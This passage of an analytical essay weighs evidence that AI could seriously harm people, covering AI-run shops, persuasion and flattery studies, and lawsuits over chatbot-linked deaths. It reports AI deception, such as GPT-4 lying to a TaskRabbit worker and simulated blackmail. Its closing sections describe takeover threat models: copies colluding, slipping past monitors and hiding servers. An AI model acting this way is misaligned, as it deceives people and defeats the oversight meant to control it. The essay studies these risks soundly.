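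The agent at the company's Stockholm café made similar mistakes about physical facts. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes the company's account that the agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, then suggested using a high-speed oven, where the eggs would probably have exploded. But hiring went smoothly. Fortune (2026) reports that when the café needed a barista, the agent advertised the job, read the applications, held phone interviews and made an offer.

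These businesses show that an agent can openly get people to do physical work for it, without blackmail or unusual persuasive skill. They are weaker evidence about an agent acting alone, because Andon Labs signed the lease, obtained the permits and legally employs all the shop's staff, so workers could trust that a real company would pay them. An agent without such a sponsor would need another way to hold money and win trust. Cryptocurrency solves part of the problem, though it would not enable an agent to sign a lease or deal with a tax inspector. The Decoder reports that RentAHuman launched with payment in stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of an ordinary currency.

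### Software and connected equipment

Software had already damaged physical equipment when Munkittrick remarked that even an AI on every computer would have no access to physical reality. In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a program that changed the speed of uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran while operators' screens showed normal readings. It damaged roughly a thousand centrifuges, according to outside estimates. The control computers were not connected to the internet, and the program probably arrived on USB drives that people carried in. In December 2015 attackers took remote control of switches in the Ukrainian power grid and cut electricity to about 225,000 customers.

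People planned both attacks, and neither was easy. Stuxnet's makers needed detailed knowledge of the equipment at one particular plant, and Ukrainian engineers restored power within hours by going to the substations and working the switches by hand. These cases show that software alone can reach physical machinery, but not that an AI agent could do the same. An agent might break into equipment, or its owner might connect it to the equipment. Luna runs its shop partly through security cameras, and a building manager could give an agent control of the heating and the door locks for equally ordinary reasons. An agent with that kind of access can cause physical effects by mistake, without breaking into anything.

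### Laboratories and factories that work to order

Manufacturers can make goods to a customer's design without knowing whether the customer is a person. Anthropic's test included a second agent, Clothius, which designed T-shirts, hats and stress balls and ordered them from outside suppliers. Some made a decent profit. Other firms make machined parts and circuit boards to order in the same way, so an agent with money could have a fairly complicated object made without owning any tools.

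An AI system can also do laboratory work by sending commands to equipment. In *Nature* in 2023, Daniil Boiko and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University described Coscientist, a system built around GPT-4 that planned chemical reactions and wrote the commands for a liquid-handling robot. It carried out two well-known kinds of reaction that join carbon atoms. People moved the sample plates between instruments but did not make the chemical decisions.

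Yudkowsky and Soares go much further, suggesting that a superintelligent AI might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. The AI would have to design something that works after few trials, because cells take time to grow and each failed experiment requires another. An agent with the skills of an ordinary professional could not do this. It would also have to deal with suppliers, many of which check orders for dangerous genetic sequences, though practice varies between companies and countries. A successful order for hats is therefore weak evidence that a laboratory would fill an order for a virus.

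### Robots

Robots would remove the need for human helpers, but Munkittrick's scepticism has held up best on this point. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are founding a laboratory to study the safety of robots and similar machines, report that models trained on large and varied collections of robot data still fail at new tasks that involve handling objects. The models also perform worse with unfamiliar objects, instructions and surroundings. One exception is π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, which has done well in kitchens and bedrooms that were new to it.

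Language models alone can't produce such skills. In π0.5's training mixture, 97.6 per cent of the examples came from sources such as different kinds of robots, web images, and tasks that people had broken into labelled steps. A separate part of the model generates the movements, rather than predicting them one token at a time as a language model does with text. A language model that can run a shop therefore can't necessarily control a robot there, even if somebody connects the two.

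Yudkowsky and Soares argue that software holds today's robots back more than hardware does, and that training in fast simulations is improving the software. The first claim fits the evidence in *Robotics companies pay people to film themselves doing dishes and chores* (Komando, 2026), which reports that robotics firms are buying footage from people who wear cameras while they do housework, because robots cannot learn hand movements from the internet. Companies would have less reason to pay for this footage if hardware were the main obstacle. The second claim is more doubtful, because Alt and colleagues say that generating realistic artificial training situations on a large scale is still an unsolved problem that is holding back the whole field.

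Most jobs in which a robot has to touch things still require a safety fence or similar equipment, according to Alt and colleagues, because current standards are meant mainly to prevent dangerous collisions. They point out that those standards don't cover less direct harm, such as a robot handing a knife to a toddler. In real-world trials, text on posters and bags has also bypassed robots' safety mechanisms, so misdirecting a robot may not require breaking into its software. For now, though, an AI that needs an unfamiliar object moved across a room would usually do better to hire a person.

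### Why developers grant access

People have an ordinary commercial reason to connect a powerful AI to the world, although Munkittrick assumed they would have to be irrational to do so. A system that can't act is worth less. Suppose a company's agent makes 200 purchases a week and an employee spends three minutes checking each one. The checks take ten hours a week. If most of the purchases are fine, the company will soon be tempted to let the agent make small ones by itself, and then larger ones.

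More access can also make an agent better at its job. In Anthropic's test, the shop improved after the company gave Claudius customer records, the cost of its stock and a web browser, along with a newer model and stricter procedures. Other companies sell access to the physical world. RentAHuman's website offers to "Give your AI a body", and the company's profile on the site of the start-up investor Y Combinator mentions a laundromat that an AI manages. The safety researchers who founded Andon Labs think AI-run businesses are coming anyway, Observer reports, and would rather run the first ones themselves and monitor every interaction.

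Companies do have reasons to hold back. If an agent buys useless eggs, its owner pays for them, so most owners will set spending limits. They have less reason to guard against harm to other people, because they may not have to pay for it. Alt and colleagues expect competition to push unsafe robots into use long before anyone has developed reliable protections. They note that employers have introduced technologies that severely injured large numbers of workers before regulation caught up. A developer could still keep an especially dangerous system on a closed network, but it would have to choose to give up revenue, and its rivals might not do the same.

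### What remains of the objection

Munkittrick's claim that AI would have no access was wrong. People gave agents credit cards, phone lines and staff without being deceived into it, because they wanted the work done or wanted to see how well it would go.

His claim that AI would find no willing helpers has proved wrong for errands and shop work. It remains largely untested for dangerous jobs, and the tests so far don't show machines outwitting people. In Anthropic's shop, it was mostly people who tricked the AI agent, Claudius. One employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that his whole department had voted for a particular name for the agent's new manager, and Claudius ended up announcing that a member of staff was the chief executive.

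The economy still depends on people for physical work. Every business described here relied on them to carry, clean, paint or repair things, and robots are far from replacing them all. This dependence is a serious obstacle for any system that would have to keep itself running without people. It protects individuals much less, because workers can refuse to help with a harmful scheme only if they can see that it is harmful, and a fraud that takes someone's savings may need no physical work.

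## Harm done through conversation

No AI agent can yet do everything a remote worker does, but AI systems already talk with more than a billion people. Conversation is therefore the first channel where people can check the claim against experience.

AI can do harm in conversation through persuasion, manipulation, flattery or dependence, which are easy to confuse. Persuasion changes a person's mind with reasons or information, as when a voter comes to support a new tax after a chatbot argues for it. Manipulation bypasses a person's judgment, for example by deceiving them, as GPT-4 did when it told the TaskRabbit worker that it had a vision impairment. Flattery means telling people what they want to hear, such as assuring a man who thinks strangers are following him that he is right. A person depends on a chatbot when they struggle to manage without it, and some users ask one whether to shower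 or eat first.

The differences between these harms matter for the premise about direction. Persuasion and manipulation usually serve somebody's purpose, but flattery and dependence can arise without one. This is because developers train models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, and people tend to give high ratings to answers that agree with them.

### Trials of persuasion

The largest trials of AI persuasion appeared in *Science* in 2025. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 language models about issues drawn from a list of 707. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with the model for about nine minutes on average, then rated their agreement again. The effect is the difference between their average final rating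 and that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved average agreement by 11.8 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and Grok-3 by 9.1. Talking to GPT-4.5 was 52 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. Models trained with ten times more computing power moved agreement by only 1.6 points more, a smaller difference than many people had feared. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point on average.

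The most effective instruction was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. It worked 27 per cent better than simply telling the model to be persuasive, and it also beat storytelling and appeals to moral values. The researchers then trained a second model to predict which replies would change minds, and used it to choose replies for a small open model that anyone can download. The small model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, about the same as an older version of GPT-4o. Safeguards on the largest commercial models would therefore not stop a propagandist with some technical skill.

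Models tended to be less accurate when they were more persuasive. Across all the trials, 81 per cent of their factual claims were accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive, because a model told to invent information made more false claims without changing more minds. A plausible explanation for the lower accuracy is that a model making 25 claims in a short conversation runs out of accurate ones.

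These trials did not compare the models with human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues first released in June 2026, made that comparison in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The first three concerned opinions on ten UK policy questions. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or to a model such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

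| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 online workers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policy questions. They had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid preparation, and they competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement was small enough to be chance, and they still lost to the AI.

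The AI won mainly by writing more. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. The set-up also put the human side at a slight disadvantage, because nobody could paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. The experiments show that a machine can make about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, far more than a person has time to make, but they give no sign that it has a mysterious power over the human mind.

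Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false, and false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. Honest and dishonest campaigners would therefore both gain from using AI, and listeners would have trouble telling them apart.

In the fourth experiment, 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for Save the Children competed with Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. On average, people who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more than a control group, and people who talked to Claude gave about 21 pence more.

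The effects mostly faded. In the 2025 trials, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When researchers contacted participants in the 2026 experiments again that September, typically ten months after the conversations about policy, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, participants received another £1, and neither Claude nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they gave.

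### From changing an opinion to causing an act

Changing someone's opinion in a trial is very different from making them act against their interests. A person who moves from 40 to 52 on a question of government policy loses nothing. They may never think about the question again, and the researchers paid them to take part. If a stranger asks someone for their life savings, that person has strong reasons to be suspicious and can stop replying, wait a day, or ask a relative or the bank. Even the donation experiment involved money that participants had only just received and a charity that few people oppose.

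Persuading people of an opinion and persuading them to act also seem to take different skills. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work finding that AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour could be uncorrelated, and that information-dense conversations were less effective at moving people to political action. Recruiting helpers for a takeover would require listeners to do far more than give a signature or a pound. These trials also did not test threats such as blackmail, which AI agents have attempted in simulations.

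The trials could also understate the danger, because they measure averages and a fraudster does not need to persuade the average person. Suppose an AI contacts a million people and one in 10,000 sends it their savings. A hundred people would lose their savings, but the average effect across the million would be too small to detect. The trials also paired strangers for one conversation at a time, so they did not measure what happens when a companion chatbot talks to the same person every night for a year.

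The persuasion trials give much stronger evidence that AI can persuade people than that it would cause severe harm. A lasting shift of two points could decide a close election, but losing an election does not amount to death, ruin or loss of freedom.

### Flattery in real conversations

In trials, models are told to change people's minds, but most harm from flattery would come from ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. Claude itself classified the conversations so that researchers did not have to read private messages. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of its severity ratings fell within one level of a human's.

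The researchers looked for conversations that could lead a person to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that were not their own, or act in ways they would not otherwise choose. The most common severe risk, found in 0.076 per cent of conversations (about one in 1,300), was to the person's grasp of reality. In the worst examples, Claude agreed emphatically that a user was a prophet or the target of a conspiracy. Claude rarely invented the belief itself; usually the user proposed it, Claude agreed, and the user then elaborated on it.

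That pattern makes cause hard to establish. A person who arrives convinced that colleagues are spying on them might have reached the same conclusions alone, or with help from an online forum. The 0.076 per cent figure counts conversations with the potential for harm. The researchers looked separately for signs that harm had followed, such as users ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators because of a false belief. They found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations. In about 0.018 per cent (the categories may overlap), users had acted in ways that did not fit their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had drafted and regretting it at once. The researchers point out that these are probably undercounts, because a person who still believes in the conspiracy will not report a problem, and a person who regrets a message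 may never come back to say so.

Some of the conversations put people other than the user at risk, including people who may never have used a chatbot. Claude supplied word-for-word romantic messages, along with manipulation tactics and advice on how many hours to wait before sending them.

Some evidence also supports the explanation that training on people's ratings encourages flattery. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received a thumbs-up more often than average. A model that Anthropic had trained to rate answers on whether they were helpful, honest and harmless also sometimes scored the riskier answer higher. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting users to be deluded. In the same ratings data, risky conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although the researchers could not tell whether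 the models had changed or the people giving feedback had.

### Attachment and dependence

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 when it launched GPT-5, but so many users protested that it restored the model for paying customers within days. The demand for GPT-4o's return surprised researchers at the company. OpenAI finally withdrew the model in February 2026, despite more protests.

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers to imagine what a smart AI could achieve if it tried to win supporters. The protests are weak evidence for that, because posting a complaint or signing a petition takes little effort, and viewers do the same for cancelled television series. They are better evidence that people may fail to shut an AI down. OpenAI wanted to retire a product that had no plan to survive, and customers' attachment still kept it running for about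 six more months.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week randomised trial of whether chatbots make people lonely or dependent. The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran the trial jointly with 981 people, who each agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they chose.

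In a month-long study, people who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it by the end, and they spent less time with other people. This held after the researchers adjusted for how lonely, dependent and sociable people had been at the start. But participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might feel lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more, without either causing the other.

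The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one made the average participant better or worse off. Average loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly over the month, and the researchers say the season or the holidays could explain these declines.

Random assignment allows a comparison between versions of the product. For a given amount of daily use, people with either voice were slightly less dependent at the end than people with text, although the advantage shrank among heavy users. But this comparison adjusts for daily use, which the voices increased, and adjusting for something that the assignment changed can reintroduce the bias that random assignment was meant to remove.

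Participants in the trial also used ChatGPT fairly lightly, averaging 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for several hours a day, the group in which dependence is most plausible.

### A small rate and a very large number of users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.07 per cent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, the figure cited earlier. It estimates that about 0.15 per cent have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that the same share show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

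OpenAI had recently given its number of weekly users as 800 million. Multiplying that by the rate for psychosis or mania gives

800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000 people a week

(The figure of about 490,000 given earlier uses the same rate and a lower number of users.) Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* made the same calculation and described the result as the number of people turning to the chatbot for mental health help. The rate doesn't measure that, because a person who shows signs of mania may be asking for help with a business plan, and it doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed.

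Some of the 560,000 are probably not ill. Suppose three users in every 10,000 have symptoms, and OpenAI's detector finds all three but also wrongly flags four of the other 9,997. It would then flag seven in 10,000, which matches the reported 0.07 per cent. More than half of those flagged would be false alarms, even though the detector would be wrong about only about one healthy user in 2,500. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and compares it to testing for a rare disease.

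Most of the people who really are ill would be ill without the chatbot. The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 300 has schizophrenia. If ChatGPT's users were typical of the world's population, more than 2.6 million of them would have had schizophrenia before they used it. Counting the people harmed by AI would require comparing what happened to them with what would have happened without the chatbot, which the calculation does not do. It also leaves out people whom the chatbot helped, perhaps by giving them a crisis line's number.

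Multiplying the weekly figure of 560,000 by 52 would not give a yearly total, because many of the same people will appear week after week. The figure is also not an upper limit, because it misses people whose symptoms do not show in what they type.

Even if talking to ChatGPT made things worse for only 1 per cent of the 560,000, that would be 5,600 people in a week. Improvements to the model also affect large numbers of people. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut the rate of responses that broke its mental health guidelines by 65 per cent. On a set of deliberately difficult conversations, the new version followed the guidelines 92 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for the previous one. These are the company's own measurements, and the clinicians who helped to judge responses agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Still, the results suggest that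 the developer could fix much of the bad behaviour, and that hundreds of millions of people had been using the worse version.

### Deaths and lawsuits

Statistics of this kind can't show that a chatbot harmed a particular person, but some plaintiffs have tried to show this in court. In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida filed *Garcia v. Character Technologies* against the company behind Character.AI, a site where users talk to fictional characters. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after months of what she described as a romantic and sexual relationship with a chatbot. She alleged that the site lacked proper safeguards, that the chatbot drew her son away from his family, and that it did not respond adequately when he wrote about harming himself. According to court documents, he was messaging the chatbot moments before he died.

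The case will not establish what caused the death. Duffy (2026), in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, reports that Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and four others. Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* quotes the filing, which describes a "mediated settlement in principle" that still needed court approval. The terms are secret. Companies settle for many reasons, including the cost and publicity of a trial, so a settlement is not an admission that the chatbot caused the death. Character.AI had already stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, reports that the company went bankrupt in October 2026.

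*Raine v. OpenAI* is closer to a direct dispute about whether a chatbot caused harm. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in San Francisco in August 2025 after their son Adam died by suicide at 16. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that Adam had suicidal thoughts before he began using ChatGPT and that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be accurate, because a chatbot can repeatedly urge someone to seek help and still make things worse at other times.

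The Raines' case does not appear to have reached a verdict. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI in the same court on 1 December. Shortly before, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families who did not yet know whether the law could hold the company responsible.

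The best evidence in the lawsuits is the transcripts, which record what the chatbot wrote and when. Investigators usually have less to go on after a suicide and must rely on what friends and relatives remember. But nobody can tell from a transcript what the person would have done without the chatbot. The cases are also a skewed sample, because lawyers file suit over the most disturbing conversations and not over those that kept someone alive.

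The users' medical histories matter in judging whether ChatGPT caused the harm. Berg (2026), in *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, describes a man with bipolar disorder who says ChatGPT deepened his delusions. His illness gives OpenAI another explanation, but it may also have made him easier to harm. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, say that he had no history of mental illness and had used ChatGPT only occasionally until he began asking it about philosophy in January 2026. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports their allegation that he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life 23 days before he died, and that nobody alerted them. If their account is right, prior illness is a less likely explanation for his death. But parents don't always know when a child is mentally ill, and no court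 has tested their account.

One case concerns harm to someone who was not in the conversation. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. His estate alleges that ChatGPT told him he was not crazy and convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him. Her estate has brought a separate suit. In April 2026 a federal judge let his estate's case continue alongside hers, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge did so partly because whether ChatGPT caused her death and whether it caused his may be different questions, neither of which he decided.

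A civil court asks whether the chatbot was, more likely than not, a substantial factor in a death, even if it was not the only cause. A verdict against OpenAI on that standard would support the weakest form of the claim, that AI able to converse as people do severely harms some people, but it would not show how many. To estimate the number, researchers would need to compare large groups of similar people who did and did not use a chatbot, or look for changes in hospital admissions when a company alters a model that millions of people use.

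## Whether such systems could overpower humanity

A chatbot can worsen thousands of lives while people remain in charge of the world. To overpower humanity, AI systems would have to win even after people noticed and resisted. Writers who ask whether AI systems could win usually assume that they would try, and set aside the question of why.

### Superintelligence or sheer numbers

The older argument relies on superintelligence. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes "cognitive superpowers", skills so advanced that nobody could compete. A system might have such skills in hacking, persuasion, strategy, making money, inventing technology and improving its own intelligence. In his scenario, the system improves itself, prepares in secret while it seems cooperative, and acts openly only when people can no longer stop it.

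In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Karnofsky argues that AI systems with roughly human skills could defeat humanity by outnumbering people and gaining more resources. By defeat he means that the systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He asks readers to imagine a fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet, comparable in size to the world's, who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. His argument is closer to the claim about AI with human-like powers than arguments that assume superhuman ones.

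Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* takes a position between the two. It rules out advanced nanotechnology, runaway self-improvement and superhuman manipulation, but still finds danger in a system that thinks 100 times as fast as a person, forgets nothing and plans better. It also argues that the odds depend on the system's surroundings. A small data centre in the middle of the Amazon jungle, or in seventeenth-century London, could do very little. Modern societies are more exposed because anybody can rent computing power almost anonymously and people deal with one another through screens.

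### Counting the copies

Karnofsky's calculation starts from the fact that training an AI system takes far more computing than running it. Once training ends, the developer can use the same chips to run copies. The number of copies that could each work for a year is

copies = training compute / (compute per second per copy × seconds in a year)

He assumes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations for training and 10¹⁴ operations a second for each copy. A year has about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds, so

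10³⁰ / (10¹⁴ × 3.16 × 10⁷) ≈ 317 million

This is about 6 per cent of the world's five billion working-age people and more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves.

The result measures a total amount of work. The number of copies that could run at once depends on how quickly the developer trained the model. *Counting AGIs*, an essay reviewing several such estimates, assumes that training takes 100 days. Chips that could perform 10³⁰ operations in that time could run nearly 1.2 billion of Karnofsky's copies at once.

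Both of Karnofsky's inputs come from a report by Ajeya Cotra, which estimates how much computing future AI will need, partly by comparison with the human brain. His footnotes show that he didn't use her central values. His figure for the computing needed to run a system is about a tenth of hers, and his training figure is about ten times the computing that she expects, in her central estimate, to be available in 2036. Changing both figures to match hers would cut the result by a factor of 100, to about three million. But Karnofsky says her central assumptions would raise the result, because under them a human-level system needs much more training and arrives later, when its developer has far more chips. The result depends on the ratio between the computing needed to train such a system and the computing needed to run it, which nobody will know until one exists.

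The training figure, at least, seems attainable. *Counting AGIs*, using code from the research group Epoch AI, projects that the largest possible training run will be 9.7 × 10²⁶ operations in 2026 and will first exceed 10³⁰ in 2034, with electricity as the main limit from 2030. With the 2026 figure and the same amount of computation to run each copy, Karnofsky's formula gives only about 307,000 copies.

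In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) used a different method for GPT-5, based on the chips that serve customers. They assumed that OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips and used about 44 per cent of it to run models. They also assumed that the chips used 4-bit numbers where the hardware allowed it and 8-bit numbers elsewhere, and reached 5 to 30 per cent of their theoretical speed. These assumptions give about 10²⁵ operations a day.

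They guessed that GPT-5 uses 50 to 300 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, to produce each token, or fragment of a word. Assuming two operations per parameter, they calculated that OpenAI could produce between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. As a check, they estimated that ChatGPT sends 4 billion messages a day, averaging 4,000 tokens each, and that other companies' software adds another 25%, for a total of 20 trillion tokens. Their final estimate was 19 trillion tokens a day.

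The number of workers then depends on what counts as one worker's day.

| What counts as one worker | Cost per day | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|
| A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours | 240,000 tokens | 80 million |
| A person doing METR's software tasks for eight hours | 800,000 to 8 million tokens | 2.4 to 24 million |
| A brain running all day at 10¹⁵ operations a second | 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations | about 116,000 |

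Denain and colleagues used the two token methods to reach a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. They describe the brain-based figure as about 500 times smaller than theirs, but it is nearer 60 times smaller. They define a worker as a person's output on tasks that GPT-5 can already do, so OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees. OpenAI has since gained chips, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts its total at the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. If nothing else had changed, the median estimate would have risen to 11 million workers.

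Speed can also make up for small numbers. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6 per cent of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person.

Far fewer agents are known to be at work. In August 2026 about 30,000 were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. This is less than half a per cent of seven million, although Anthropic had about two thirds as much computing power as OpenAI at the end of 2025. The two figures measure different things, since Anthropic's count leaves out everything Claude does for customers, and one agent may do several people's work or be waiting for a program to finish. Even so, Karnofsky's population would be about ten thousand times as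 large as the one Anthropic reported.

### From numbers to victory

A small group can overpower a much larger population. Around 1900 Britain ruled nearly 300 million people in India with fewer than 200,000 Britons there, partly because many Indians served as its soldiers and clerks. Control depended on which side could organise and get the other side's people to cooperate.

Copies of one model might organise unusually well, since they would probably have the same aims and could predict one another's decisions. Karnofsky suggests that they could open email accounts and write to each other. But each copy normally sees only its own task, so it would have to find the others and agree on a plan before a person or a monitoring program noticed. If 30,000 copies joined a plot and each independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving it away, the chance that none of them did would be (1 − 1/10,000)^30,000,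 or about 5 per cent. Identical copies are not independent, though, so if one would keep the secret, perhaps they all would.

A leak also has to reach somebody who understands it. At Anthropic, an automated monitor checks every action by these agents before it happens. In August it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000, according to Mint. Another system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for automated review, and people look at about 50 of them. Most of the defence against a plot among AI agents therefore consists of other AI. If the monitor were a copy of the model it was watching, it might let the model's harmful actions through.

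AI agents need chips and electricity to run. OpenAI's computing used about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough to supply roughly 1.5 million American homes. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their hardware from companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. The developer, the data centre's owner and the electricity company could each cut off a population of hostile agents running on that hardware.

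Karnofsky accepts that this would make a takeover harder, so in his scenario the systems acquire an "AI headquarters" where they can run servers without interference. They might recruit human allies with money, threats or promises of good treatment later, and have them rent it in their own names. Or they might take over a company's servers while making the servers appear to do their normal work. Once the headquarters had enough weapons or allies, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

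The estimate for GPT-5 of seven million workers on 480,000 chips is about 15 workers per chip, so a hidden site with 1,000 rented chips could support about 15,000 workers. The brain-based method gives about 240. A group of 15,000 skilled workers could run a formidable criminal organisation, but it could not defeat an army. To grow, it would need money and a steady supply of chips that people manufacture and deliver. *Counting AGIs* describes the supply chains for those chips as fragile and notes that a war over Taiwan could badly disrupt them.

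AI systems trying to overpower humanity would have plenty of other chips to rent or break into. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that much of the world's AI computing lies outside the leading developers. However, other AI systems use those chips, and those systems might help to defend people. OpenAI had the most computing of the five leading developers at the end of 2025, but only about 28 per cent of their combined total.

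Karnofsky answers that a balance of power between companies or countries won't protect people if AI systems everywhere have aims that conflict with people's and are willing to work together. This assumes a great deal. A system from an American company and one from a Chinese company could both be misaligned and still have different aims. If one expected the other to end up in charge, it might do better to report the plot. But developers train their systems in similar ways, so the systems might go wrong in similar ways. People would also need to know which systems to trust. Still, if systems from different companies don't cooperate, a hostile population of systems from any one developer would face opponents with more chips.

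### The dispute over rapid self-improvement

A small hostile group would be much more dangerous if it could quickly become superintelligent. In "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues against expecting such rapid growth. He points out that researchers use up the easy ideas first, so each new advance takes more work. By the 2010s, doubling the density of computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. He adds that improving one part of a process soon exposes a bottleneck in another, that hardware has physical limits, and that exponential growth in computing has often brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess. He thinks predicting runaway growth despite these obstacles requires strong evidence, which he doesn't find in Bostrom or Chalmers.

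In a simple model, whether AI progress speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research on AI, so that each doubling of its efficiency also doubles the number of researchers. If each doubling takes k times as much research as the one before, it takes k/2 times as long. If the first takes a year and k is 1.5, the next takes nine months, and in theory an infinite number of doublings would fit into four years. If k is 3, the next takes 18 months and progress slows down.

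Thorstad's own example gives a low value of k. Chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, and the research needed to double it rose 18-fold over that period. Each doubling therefore took only about 15 per cent more research than the last, so k was about 1.15. If AI research resembles chip research, the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas would not by itself prevent an explosion.

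His point about bottlenecks is more damaging, because the model leaves out experiments. More researchers can't test more ideas unless they also have more chips. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* adds that copies of an AI researcher use chips that could otherwise run experiments, so a laboratory should run the copies only if their ideas are better than those of the best human researchers. OpenAI also expects that computing power may become a more important limit as other obstacles shrink. Some knowledge takes time to gain, however much computing power is available. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports Anthropic's observation that even a self-improving AI could not quickly learn what a drug does over decades of use. A system trying to develop a new weapon might likewise have to wait for tests.

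Evidence from inside AI companies shows that AI is already speeding up some of their research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models' success rate on a test of reproducing published research from its code and data rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Anthropic's staff also merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR (2026) calculated that this means each researcher's total output at least doubled, provided the new code is as good as the old and no wordier. In one standard economic model, if coding used to take half of a researcher's time, producing eight times as much code multiplies total output by √8, or about 2.8.

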